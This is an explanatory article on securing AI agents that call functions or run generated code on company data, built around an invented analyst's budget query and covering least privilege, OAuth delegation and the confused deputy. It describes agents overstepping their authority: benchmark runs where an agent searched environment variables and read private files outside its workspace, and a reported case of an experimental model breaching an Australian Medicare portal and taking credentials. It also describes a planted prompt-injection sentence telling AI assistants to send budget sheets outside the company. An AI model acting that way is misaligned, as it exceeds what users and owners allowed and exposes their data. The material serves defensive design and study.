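# Security of AI agents that run model-generated code and function calls on company data and user devices

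## How a model's functions and programs reach company data

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it has finished the task. Companies connect agents to document stores, expense databases, mail systems and staff computers. The model produces only text. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, acts on some of that text, either by running functions that the model names or by running programs that the model has written. In both cases, the software acting for the user can usually reach much more than her request requires. How much more it can reach, and whether anyone would notice, depends on parts of the system that she never sees.

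### Dana's question and the parts that handle it

Dana, an analyst, asks her company's agent which teams overspent their travel budget in the third quarter. Dana, her company and their figures are invented.

She types the question into a browser on her laptop. The laptop is her access device, the general name for whatever computer, phone or browser a person uses to reach an agent. The browser passes the question to the orchestrator, which runs on a company server, and the orchestrator sends it to the model along with descriptions of four functions that the model may request:

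- `search_documents` takes a query and returns the titles and identifiers of matching documents.
- `read_document` takes an identifier and returns the document's text.
- `query_expenses` takes a team and a quarter and returns the expense lines from the finance database.
- `send_message` takes a recipient and a text and delivers the message.

The documents are in a data store, which can be any document repository, database or search index that holds an organisation's data. This one holds 10,000 documents, of which Dana may open 1,200. Her request covers all 40 documents on file about travel in the third quarter, but only 12 are needed to answer it, the approved budget sheets of the company's twelve teams. That leaves 8,800 documents that Dana may not open, 1,160 that she may open but that are unrelated to her question, and 28 that are related but don't change the answer. Answering her question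 doesn't require `send_message`, which is on the list because the same agent serves colleagues who want it to send messages.

Each time the orchestrator runs a function, it presents a credential, a secret such as a key or token that proves what its holder may do. The store uses the credential to decide what to allow, and receives no other information about who typed the question. If the credential represents Dana, the functions can open 1,200 documents, but if it belongs to the agent service as a whole, they may be able to open all 10,000.

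The store's own rules determine what a credential can reach. An access control list is attached to an object, such as a document, and names who may access it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the term this way in its glossary. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to everyone who does a certain job. The nearest term in the 1975 glossary is "protection group", an identity that several people may use. Dana probably gets access to most of her 1,200 documents through a role such as "finance analyst", and to only a few because her name is on a list.

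### One function call at a time

A function call, also known as a tool call, is a structured request by the model to run one named function with given arguments. According to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. The application (here, the orchestrator) sends the model a request with a list of functions. The model returns a function call. The application executes the function with the arguments from the call, then sends the output back in a second request. The model then returns either a final answer or more calls. If it returns more calls, the application executes them and the process repeats.

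To answer Dana's question, the model first runs a search, which returns the 40 titles. It picks out the 12 budget sheets and requests them with `read_document`, then requests each team's spending with `query_expenses`. One search, 12 reads and 12 expense queries make 25 function calls. If the model makes them one at a time, it needs 26 passes. In each pass, the model runs once over everything in its context (the text it has to work from). All the budget sheets and expense lines enter that context, and the model has to add up the amounts there.

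Models can also make several calls in one turn. In *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, Navid (2025) asked a Claude model a very similar question about which engineers had exceeded their third-quarter travel budget, and the model requested the expense records of all eight engineers at once. This shortens the wait, but all the results still enter the model's context before it chooses what to do next.

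This is slow and expensive, but it helps with security. After each result, the model can correct a bad search or a wrong file, and the orchestrator can pause so a person can review the next call.

Many agents now reach their functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 so that developers would not have to build a separate connector for every pairing of agent and system. The latest version is dated 28 July 2026, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026).

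### The same question as one program

A generated program is code that the model writes and the orchestrator has run, and it may call many functions without returning to the model in between. Anthropic's name for this is programmatic tool calling. The company presented it in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) with a worked example close to Dana's question: a check of twenty team members against their travel budgets. For Dana, the model might write this:

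```python
hits = json.loads(await search_documents({"query": "Q3 travel budget"}))
sheets = [h for h in hits if h["type"] == "budget sheet"]   # 12 of the 40
over = []
for s in sheets:
    budget = json.loads(await read_document({"id": s["id"]}))
    lines = json.loads(await query_expenses(
        {"team": budget["team"], "quarter": "Q3"}))
    spent = sum(x["amount"] for x in lines)
    if spent > budget["limit"]:
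        over.append((budget["team"], spent, budget["limit"]))
print(over)
```

The word `await` makes the program wait for a function's result, and `json.loads` turns the returned text into data that the code can sort and add.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, the program starts in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. When it calls `search_documents`, it pauses, and Anthropic's interface sends the developer, here Dana's company, a request with the function's name and arguments. The company's orchestrator searches the company's store and returns the result. The program then resumes where it stopped, with the 40 hits in a variable, and runs until the next call. When the program ends, the model receives only the program's printed output.

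Answering Dana's question now takes two passes of the model, one to write the program and one to turn the printed list into an answer. The orchestrator still handles all 25 function calls. The budget sheets and expense lines go into the container and never enter the model's context.

Once the program pauses, the orchestrator has about four minutes to reply. After that, the call fails with a timeout error inside the program, and Anthropic notes that the model typically tries it again. Repeating `query_expenses` is harmless, but repeating `send_message` may deliver the same message twice, because the first call may have sent it before timing out. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the guide to a rival feature that pauses and resumes programs in the same way, advises developers to design functions so that a repeated call does not repeat an unsafe effect.

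### The allowed_callers field

Developers choose, for each function, whether programs should call it. Anthropic's field for this, `allowed_callers`, takes one or both of two values. Anthropic writes that with `direct`, the default, Claude "is guided to call this tool directly", and that with the value naming the code execution tool, Claude is "guided" to call the function only from within code. With both values, the model may do either.

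Anthropic describes the field as guiding the model, which means it influences what the model tends to write but doesn't make the other route impossible. Suppose Dana's company marks `send_message` as `direct` because it wants no program to send messages. The company should not assume that this prevents programs from calling the function. Guidance may hold in nearly every run and fail in the one run that an attacker has prepared. OpenAI uses a field of the same name and describes it more firmly: if a developer lists only programs as callers, "only code in a program item can call the tool".

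Anthropic enforces some limits on the field. Its toolsets for operating a computer or a browser accept only `direct`, and programs cannot call functions that arrive through its MCP connector. The interface also rejects a developer's request to force a direct call to a function that lacks the `direct` value. None of these limits covers an ordinary function such as `send_message`.

A company that wants a firm rule can enforce it in the orchestrator. Every function call that reaches the orchestrator has a `caller` field, which records whether the call came directly from the model or from a program, and if from a program, which run of it. Anthropic recommends the field for debugging, but an orchestrator could also use it to refuse calls. For example, if a program calls `send_message`, the orchestrator could return an error and not send the message. This check takes a few lines of ordinary code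 and works whatever the model has written.

### Why vendors built it this way

The documented reasons for calling functions from a program are cost and speed. Developers pay for a model by the token, a fragment of a word, and every intermediate result in the context adds tokens. In Anthropic's travel-budget example, the program processes more than 2,000 expense lines, about 200 kilobytes, and returns about one kilobyte to the model. Across a set of complex research tasks, average use fell 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens. A program that makes twenty calls also saves time by avoiding at least nineteen passes of the model.

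Later measurements by Anthropic mostly show the same pattern. On a project-management benchmark with 75 functions, the programs reduced billed input tokens by about 38 percent with no change in accuracy. On two web research benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 11 percent with 24 percent fewer input tokens. On a benchmark of airline, retail and telecom tasks, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, the programs did not improve scores and cost about 8 percent more. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but it had little reason to invent this unfavorable result.

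Navid's run is the most useful for Dana's case. The program cut the total from 110,473 tokens to 15,919, but saved only half a second out of about 35. Both versions needed four requests to the model, because the version with direct calls had bundled them. This was a single run on mock data, so the exact numbers mean little. It does suggest that for a question of this size, a program reliably saves tokens, but how much time it saves depends on how the model would otherwise have arranged its calls.

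The token savings come from the model not reading intermediate results, which also reduces oversight. A company therefore cannot get the full savings without accepting some loss of oversight.

### What changes for security

If the model leaves out the line in Dana's program that selects budget sheets, the loop opens all 40 documents instead of 12. If it also writes a vaguer search, the loop opens whatever the search returns, up to everything the credential allows. With direct calls, the model would have to request each document and take its text into the context, which would slow the process down. In a loop, a thousand extra calls add nothing to the model's work. Dana may well receive the same correct list of teams whether the program read 12 documents or 1,200, so she can't tell from the list how many it read.

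The orchestrator, however, can detect this because every call by the program passes through it, and each call counts separately toward the rate limits on function calls. The program has to pause at each call for technical reasons, which also gives the orchestrator a chance to check the call. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principle behind such checks complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. OpenAI similarly tells developers to check arguments and permissions on each call, even when it comes from a program that OpenAI hosts. Such a check establishes that the credential permits the access, but not that Dana's question requires it.

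The program and the functions may also run in different places with different permissions. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* specifies that the container has no internet access. Under this arrangement, the program needs no credential for the company's store and can get the documents only by calling the functions, which run on the company's side with the company's credential. A developer can instead run the generated code inside the company's own application. Anthropic lists this option as the one that needs the least rebuilding, but warns that it "runs untrusted code outside of a sandbox", which is an environment that limits what a program can touch. A program run this way may be able to reach the server's files, network connections and stored keys, and it doesn't have to go through the four functions. Two companies could therefore offer the model the same list of functions but expose very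 different amounts of data.

Running the program also puts company data on another firm's servers. The container may hold twelve budget sheets and a quarter's expenses even if the model processes only one line of output, and Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days. OpenAI runs each program in a fresh runtime that keeps no program state afterwards, but a company still has to check how long the other services in the request keep data.

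The documents may also contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text planted in data so that a model reading them follows them as instructions. For example, one of the 40 travel documents might contain a sentence telling AI assistants to send the budget sheets to an outside address. With direct calls, that sentence enters the model's context when the model opens the document, and the model could follow it by calling `send_message`. In the program above, the sentence would be text in a variable and could not alter the running code, which the model wrote before opening any document. Anthropic presents keeping this data out of the model's context as a privacy benefit, since intermediate results stay in the execution environment unless the program returns them.

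This protection holds only if the program keeps the planted sentence out of what it returns to the model. If the program prints extracts from the documents for the model to judge, the model reads the planted sentence and may write its next program under that influence. Function results can also be dangerous without the model reading them. Anthropic warns that they can contain code or commands, which a program may execute if it treats a result as code. A program that adds up numbers is safer in both respects than one that handles free text, so the way the model writes the program affects how exposed Dana's company is.

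All of these dangers grow with the program's permissions. The standard remedy is least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's classic statement of the rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They compared the rule to the military rule of "need-to-know".

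For Dana's question, least privilege clearly excludes `send_message` and the 8,800 documents she may not open. It also excludes the 1,160 documents she may open on other days for other purposes, although an access control list that checks only her name will allow access to them. The rule is harder to apply to individual documents. Nobody can tell which 12 the answer needs until the search has run, so any permission fixed beforehand has to be somewhat too wide. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, and treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble that a designer should investigate.

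## What it means to reach beyond the intended data

Any permission that a company sets before the search runs will be somewhat too broad for Dana's question, but allowing access to 28 extra documents is very different from allowing access to 9,988. Measuring the difference requires distinguishing four sets of documents that people usually group together under the word "access".

### Four sets of documents

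- R, the reachable set, contains every document that the program can open with the credentials it uses.
- P, the permitted set, contains every document that the company's rules let Dana open.
- A, the authorised set, contains the documents that her request gives the agent leave to use.
- N, the needed set, contains the documents without which the agent cannot answer correctly.

In Dana's case, P has 1,200 members, A has 40 and N has 12. P contains A, and A contains N. The size of R depends on the credential the orchestrator presents.

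An engineer can look up R and P, because R follows from the choice of credential and P from the company's roles and access control lists. A is harder to determine, because it follows from what Dana typed and what she meant, and it isn't recorded in any company list.

The excess is R minus N, the documents that the program can open but doesn't need. As long as N lies wholly inside R, its size is |R| − |N|, where the bars mean "the number of documents in". Each excess document falls into one of three groups, depending on which of the other sets it belongs to:

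| Credential | R | Excess (R minus N) | Outside P | In P, outside A | In A, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole store | 10,000 | 9,988 | 8,800 | 1,160 | 28 |
| Dana's own rights | 1,200 | 1,188 | 0 | 1,160 | 28 |
| Scope matching her request | 40 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Replacing the agent service's credential with Dana's own removes about 88 percent of the excess, but 99 of every 100 documents that the program can still open are unrelated to the answer. Excluding these 1,160 unrelated documents requires a scope (the set of actions and data that a credential or policy allows) limited to what the request needs.

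The excess measures how much data a program can reach beyond what was intended, not what the program does with its access. A program that holds a credential for the whole store may open only the 12 budget sheets and do nothing wrong. Even if a program is confined to the 40 travel documents, it can do real damage by sending one of them to a competitor. The excess also counts a canteen menu the same as a salary list. It is useful for comparing two designs of the same system, but much less useful for judging how dangerous either one is.

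### Four kinds of failure

So far, the sets P and A cover only reading. A program can also send, change or delete a document, so the sets have to contain actions and not just documents. For example, A includes reading the marketing team's budget sheet but not sending it to a supplier. With actions included, the sets yield four kinds of failure.

The first is access outside P. A program with the service's credential opens a salary review, one of the 8,800 documents closed to Dana. This breaks the company's rules no matter what she asked for. If a figure from the review appears in the answer she receives, she has also learned something the company meant to keep from her.

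Overreach is an action that the system allows but the principal's request did not authorise. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Opening the salary review also fits that definition, but the plain case lies inside P and outside A, such as when the program reads Dana's notes on a recruitment round while looking for travel budgets. In the store's log, that access looks like Dana's ordinary work. Existing controls are less likely to catch this kind than the other three.

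Data can reach the wrong recipient even if every document the program reads lies inside A. The failure occurs when the data leave, as in EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Limits on reading reduce the amount of data at risk but don't prevent the disclosure.

Unwanted changes or deletions harm the data itself, as when an agent deleted data belonging to the company PocketOS. None of Dana's four functions can delete anything, but a generated program that runs outside a sandbox may be able to delete data without calling them.

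### Three causes

Suppose that the program reads all 1,200 of Dana's documents. A prompt injection in one of the travel documents may have caused this. The model may also have acted on its own initiative, searching the rest of Dana's files for a hint because one budget sheet gave no limit. Or the generated code may have contained an error, such as a missing filter, that made it read documents the model had not planned to read. The store would log the same 1,200 reads in each case.

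These causes call for different repairs. A filter that detects planted instructions has no effect on a missing line of code, and a test that catches the missing line won't catch a program that does exactly what the model intended. A limit on permissions, by contrast, works the same way whatever the cause. This is the attraction of a proposal called *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which ties permissions to a single task and aims to stop every operation that departs from it, "regardless of why the deviation occurs". (Stopping, in this proposal, means that the user sees a permission dialog.)

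The cause still matters for how much harm to expect. An error in the code opens documents by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the document and the recipient, so one successful injection may do more harm than a hundred errors. Initiative and error are also harder to tell apart than the example suggests. If the model takes "third quarter" to mean the calendar quarter when the company counts from April, the code correctly carries out a plan based on a misreading of the request.

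### Hard cases

Suppose the company cut one team's travel limit in August and recorded this only in a memo about a reorganisation. Dana is allowed to open the memo, and the answer would be wrong without it, but it isn't one of the 40 documents about third-quarter travel. The memo is therefore in N and P but, on a literal reading, not in A.

Asking a question should not count as authorising whatever the answer requires, because then A would always contain N, and an agent could justify opening any file on the ground that it was useful. The agent should instead treat need as a reason to ask Dana, who would surely agree. If the memo were among the 8,800 documents closed to her, her agreement would not be enough, since she cannot pass on a right she lacks. Someone with authority over the memo would have to decide.

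The excess figure also doesn't count needed documents that a scope leaves out, such as the memo. A scope of 40 documents omits the memo, but its excess is still 28. The omission shows up in the opposite difference, N minus R, which now contains one document. A company that judged its scopes by excess alone would keep cutting them until its agents gave wrong answers.

An agent can exceed its authority without causing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user named Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns suggestions, but by then it has archived several threads and deleted a handful of promotions. Emily loses nothing important. The researchers still count this as a failure, because she asked for recommendations, and an agent that exceeds its instructions damages trust whatever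 the outcome. A practical reason also supports their view, since Emily could confirm that the deletions were harmless only by going through the mailbox herself, which is the work she had wanted to hand over.

This principle needs limits, or it would rule out everything an agent does. Dana never mentioned searching the store, but her question clearly covers it, because a request includes the ordinary steps for fulfilling it. Careful readers disagree about how far those steps extend. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a user tells the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The agent also sends the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought the extra details went beyond the instruction, while the AI model judging the same run accepted them as context. Their judgments differed over what "dates" covered, not over what the agent had sent,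 so better logging would not have settled the disagreement.

### AuthorizationBench

The same researchers built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often agents go beyond their instructions. They started with 44 real cases of this, collected from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. For each case, they recorded the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions the source identified as unauthorised. By varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, they arrived at 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and office work.

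Most of the pressures are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the relevant ones, or a proper route that takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure is malicious and comes from a planted command, or from a forged policy or approval that makes the agent's authority look wider than it is.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort (a setting for how much working the model produces before it acts) in each of three ready-made orchestrators, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. A simulated user replied to the agent's questions, refused any unauthorised action it proposed, and volunteered no information. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the records of the runs. A person who judged 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97 about whether the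 agent had overstepped.

Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 percent of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6 percent, for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's orchestrator. The choice of orchestrator also affected the rates of individual models. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 13.5 percent of its runs in OpenAI's orchestrator and 18.9 percent in Anthropic's.

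Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1 percent contained an unauthorised action, almost the same share as among all runs. The researchers therefore could not tell from an agent's success whether it had kept within its instructions, and neither can Dana when she receives a correct list of overspending teams.

In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure, which the agent was supposed to find in its workspace, the folder set aside for its files. The agent listed the machine's running processes and its environment variables, where software often keeps credentials. It then searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and continued until it ran out of steps. If the file belonged to the user, a check of the user's own access rights would not have stopped the agent from reading it.

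#### What the rates measure

The researchers left the listed unauthorised actions unblocked to observe what agents do when no access control stops them. The 19.2 percent therefore measures how models behave, not how often a protected system would fail. If the store limited Dana's program to the 40 documents, a model with the same tendencies would make the same attempts and get an error.

Zhang and colleagues also write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to exceed what she authorised. Their data don't support that prediction, because they built the tasks from known failures and put some pressure into each one. They acknowledge that public cases may reflect which failures people report. Dana's question, with its budget sheets neatly filed, might produce far less overstepping. The rate may also understate overstepping, because the judge looked only for actions listed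 in advance and no run lasted much longer than five minutes. The rate is better suited to comparing models and conditions than to predicting what will happen in a particular company.

Another benchmark paper, *DelegationBench* (2026), points out that AuthorizationBench measures one kind of error, overreach, and only when agents act. An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on that measure. AuthorizationBench does report task completion separately, and the weakest configuration finished only 60.8 percent of its tasks.

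A single clean run is also weak evidence that an agent will stay within the intended data. The researchers ran 30 of the cases three times each in all 24 configurations. In 24.3 percent of the case-configuration pairs, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs. Companies run the same agent on similar requests every day, so this figure is more relevant to their risk than the result of any single run.

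#### Pressure, harm, reasoning and asking

The researchers compared ordinary pressure with malicious planted instructions, known as injection, using 87 pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 percent under injection, and the rate was higher under ordinary pressure for all four models and all three orchestrators. A company that defends its agents only against injection therefore leaves a frequent cause of overstepping unaddressed. Injection could still be at least as dangerous, because the test injections were prepared in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works and will aim for the action that benefits them most.

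The prospect of direct harm made little difference to how often agents overstepped. In 91 further pairs, the unauthorised action caused direct harm, such as a loss of money or a breach of privacy, in one version but not in the other. The overstep rate was 17.9 percent with direct harm and 20.8 percent without, a gap that could easily be chance. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6 percent of all oversteps in the benchmark, and an evaluation that scored only direct harm would have missed them.

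More reasoning did not help overall either. The rate was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2 to 19.6 percent. Developers who raise the reasoning setting for safety should check its effect on their model.

Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, orchestrator, reasoning effort and field. It may not be causal, since the tasks that prompt a question may differ from those that don't. The simulated user also always answers and never tires, so consulting a busy colleague may work less well. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked something, it did so only after its first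 unauthorised action, when the user could object but no longer prevent it. These figures don't establish when an agent should ask.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent went beyond its intended data on a real government system. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The company intended its models to answer such questions from published statistics, according to its statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

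After an OpenAI model had difficulty getting the figures, it took unauthorised actions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

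OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australian officials said the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. However, OpenAI's account of the credentials changed, even though it ran the agent and held its records. In its first email to Services Australia, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials. In its public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

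The agent entered the portal on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia until 10 September. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In November, his government accepted recommendations that include requiring AI companies to report such incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*.

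In terms of the four sets, N was a few spending figures and A was published statistics. The internal files were outside both, and also outside P, since OpenAI had no right to open them. According to the company, the trouble began when the model met an obstacle in an ordinary research task, which suggests that it acted on its own initiative. This is also a much more serious form of the memo problem. The model may well have needed data that it couldn't find in public, but it had no authority to take them.

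The case also makes R harder to define. Nobody had given the agent a credential for the internal files, so a list of its credentials would not have shown that it could reach them. If a model can find weaknesses in other organisations' systems, R has to include everything it can actually open, which no one can list beforehand. The figure of 9,988 excess documents in Dana's case is correct only if the store's own controls work and the program can't get into her company's other systems.

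Sometimes it is also uncertain what an agent is permitted to read. OpenAI's review found that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of the Victorian health department, and had retrieved configuration data and aggregate survey results. IT-Online reports the company's view that it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the responsible agency's policies. The key gave the agents access to the data but did not establish which of it they were permitted to read.

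Information Age reports that the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI says that attempts to bypass the institute's access controls failed, and that the material its agents downloaded there appears to have been public. The agent tried to go beyond published statistics at both sites, but succeeded only at the Medicare portal, where the controls did not stop it.

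## Whose authority the program runs with

Dana's company has to choose whose credential the orchestrator presents to the data store. The orchestrator could use one account for all the agent service's work, a token that represents Dana, or an identity that belongs to the agent alone.

### Three arrangements for one request

A service account belongs to software, not a person. The company puts the account's key in the orchestrator's settings, and every employee's requests then reach the store under the same name. If the account can open all 10,000 documents, the store will release a salary review to Dana's program, because the request doesn't identify Dana. The store's log records only that the agent service read the document, so an investigator has to match it against the orchestrator's records to find out who requested the review.

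A delegated token is a temporary credential that lets software use some of a user's rights. If the agent uses Dana's token, the store can refuse it the 8,800 documents she isn't allowed to open. The usual standards for such tokens, called OAuth, let a user give a program access to a service without sharing her password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways of acting for someone. Under impersonation, the store cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. Under delegation, the token identifies Dana as its subject and can name the agent in a field called `act`, short for actor. An investigator who found 1,200 reads within a minute could use this field to tell whether Dana or the agent made them.

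The company can also give the agent its own identity and role. Suppose the role covers 600 documents about travel and budgets, including the 40 needed for Dana's request and 200 that she may not open. That is half as many documents as the agent could reach with her token, but if she asks for any of those 200, the store will let the agent open them. The log records the agent's identity, which makes the agent easier to investigate or switch off than a shared account, but it doesn't record Dana's.

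| Arrangement | What the store receives | What it can refuse | What its log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | The service's identity | Only what lies outside the service's rights | The service, whoever asked |
| Delegated token | Dana's identity, and possibly the agent's | The 8,800 documents outside Dana's rights | Dana, and possibly the agent |
| Agent's own identity | The agent's identity | The 9,400 documents outside the agent's role | The agent, but not Dana |

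If the token names both Dana and the agent, the store could apply a stricter rule and open a document only when both have the right to it. In this example, that would leave 400 documents. The rule helps more when the agent's job is narrow. An agent that serves every department needs a role that covers nearly everything, so the rule would block little that Dana's own rights don't already block.

Tokens record both names less routinely than the standard might suggest, because the authorisation server, which issues them, decides whether to include the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. It proposes a solution, but it is an individual draft, not an agreed standard.

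Many agents have started with a fixed credential. The blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) looked at the official MCP servers (programs that offer a system's functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol) from Grafana, GitHub and Stripe. Each server took one credential when it started and used it for everything. Grafana's was a service account token, while GitHub's was one person's access token, so anyone who shared that running server would act with that person's rights. The post called this a rational choice because developers had no standard way to pass a user's identity to the systems behind the server, and the emerging alternative meant adding OAuth to every server.

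### A delegated token from sign-in to call

The protocol now offers companies a more complete route. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, and Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that lets a company control access centrally. For Dana's question, the process works like this:

1. Dana signs in through her company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The orchestrator receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
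2. She or the company consents. Under the basic rules, her browser opens a page where she approves the access. Under the extension, the identity provider applies company policy and she sees no such page.
3. The orchestrator exchanges the ID token at the identity provider for a signed grant, which states that Dana, through this agent, may reach this document server. It then gives the grant to the authorisation server and receives an access token.
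4. The orchestrator sends the access token with the `read_document` call. The document server checks that the token names it as the audience, the server for which the token is valid, and that the token has not expired.
5. If the token's scope also covers reading, the server can run the call with Dana's rights and return the document.

In the sample code in Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the grant lasts 300 seconds and works only once. The authorisation server checks the grant's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and that it names the expected agent and document server. The server takes the permitted scope from the grant and ignores any scope in the orchestrator's request. The resulting access token records both the user and the agent's registered name, so a log can include both even without an `act` field.

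That access token also lasts 300 seconds. To renew it, the orchestrator must go back to the identity provider, which can refuse if Dana has left the company. According to the extension's documentation, withdrawing access at the identity provider takes effect immediately. In the sample code, however, a token issued just before the withdrawal could still work for almost five minutes.

The audience check prevents a server from using Dana's token elsewhere. Suppose her agent also connects to an outside booking service. If the document server accepted any token from the company's authorisation server, a dishonest booking service could use the token her agent sent it to read her documents. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires servers to reject tokens meant for other servers and forbids them to pass on a client's token. If the document server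 needs data from another system, it must use a separate token. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange for this situation, and the new token in their example expires after one minute.

The scope could in principle tie the token to Dana's question, but `files:read`, one example scope in the protocol's rules, specifies a kind of action rather than a set of 40 documents. Choosing a scope that fits the task is a separate problem.

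Scopes can also widen during a session. If a token lacks a required scope, the server returns an error naming it. The orchestrator should then request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. This keeps permissions that other operations still need, but after a long session the agent may hold permissions that its current task doesn't require.

Consent has a similar weakness. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) uses the example of an assistant that fetches a board document. She observes that OAuth records the user's consent once, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls. Even a valid grant, she writes, doesn't establish that "the agent should have wanted it".

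### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority led it to. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in the directory SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, where Tymshare kept its billing records too. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

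Hardy's explanation rests on three premises:

1. The deputy holds authority of its own. The compiler could write in SYSX even when the customer who ran it could not.
2. The request names an object without carrying authority for it. The customer supplied a file name, which proved nothing about his right to write to that file.
3. The deputy cannot separate the wishes it serves when it uses its authority. The compiler was supposed to write statistics on its own authority and debugging output on the customer's, but had no way to express the difference.

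Together, these let a customer use the compiler's authority by typing a file name. Hardy insisted that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Finding the problem beforehand would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The obvious repairs failed. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. Refusing only the billing file would not have been enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files. The engineers then added a command that let a program choose which authority to use. This would have stopped the attack, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

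The argument also applies to the travel document whose planted sentence tells AI assistants to send the budget sheets to an outside address. Suppose a supplier put the sentence there. The first premise holds because the agent can read the sheets and the supplier can't. The second holds because the sentence names the sheets but includes no permission to read them. Finally, the model processes Dana's question and the supplier's sentence as one text, and the orchestrator attaches the same credential to whatever call the model produces. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection in these terms, as untrusted content that borrows a user's authority.

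The third premise is harder to remove for a model than for a compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which was which. A model has no such fixed lines, and a single call may result from both texts. A command for choosing an authority would help less, because a model that had followed the planted sentence could also choose Dana's authority to carry it out.

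### What Dana's own token prevents

A company can try to remove the first premise by giving the agent no authority of its own and running everything with the user's token. This does stop one attack. If the agent used a broad service account, Dana could ask it for a salary review she isn't allowed to read and get it, just as Tymshare's customer got the compiler to write to the billing file. The store denies that request when the agent uses her token.

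Dana's token doesn't stop the supplier, because he is trying to use her authority through the agent. The budget sheets are among her 1,200 documents. When the agent follows his instructions and reads them, the token is valid, names the right audience and has not expired. If the agent can also send messages for Dana, it can send the sheets outside the company without any system refusing a call.

Dana's token therefore reduces the number of documents at risk to 1,200, but it does not affect whether the attack works on those. The reduction would be small for a finance director who is allowed to open 9,000 documents.

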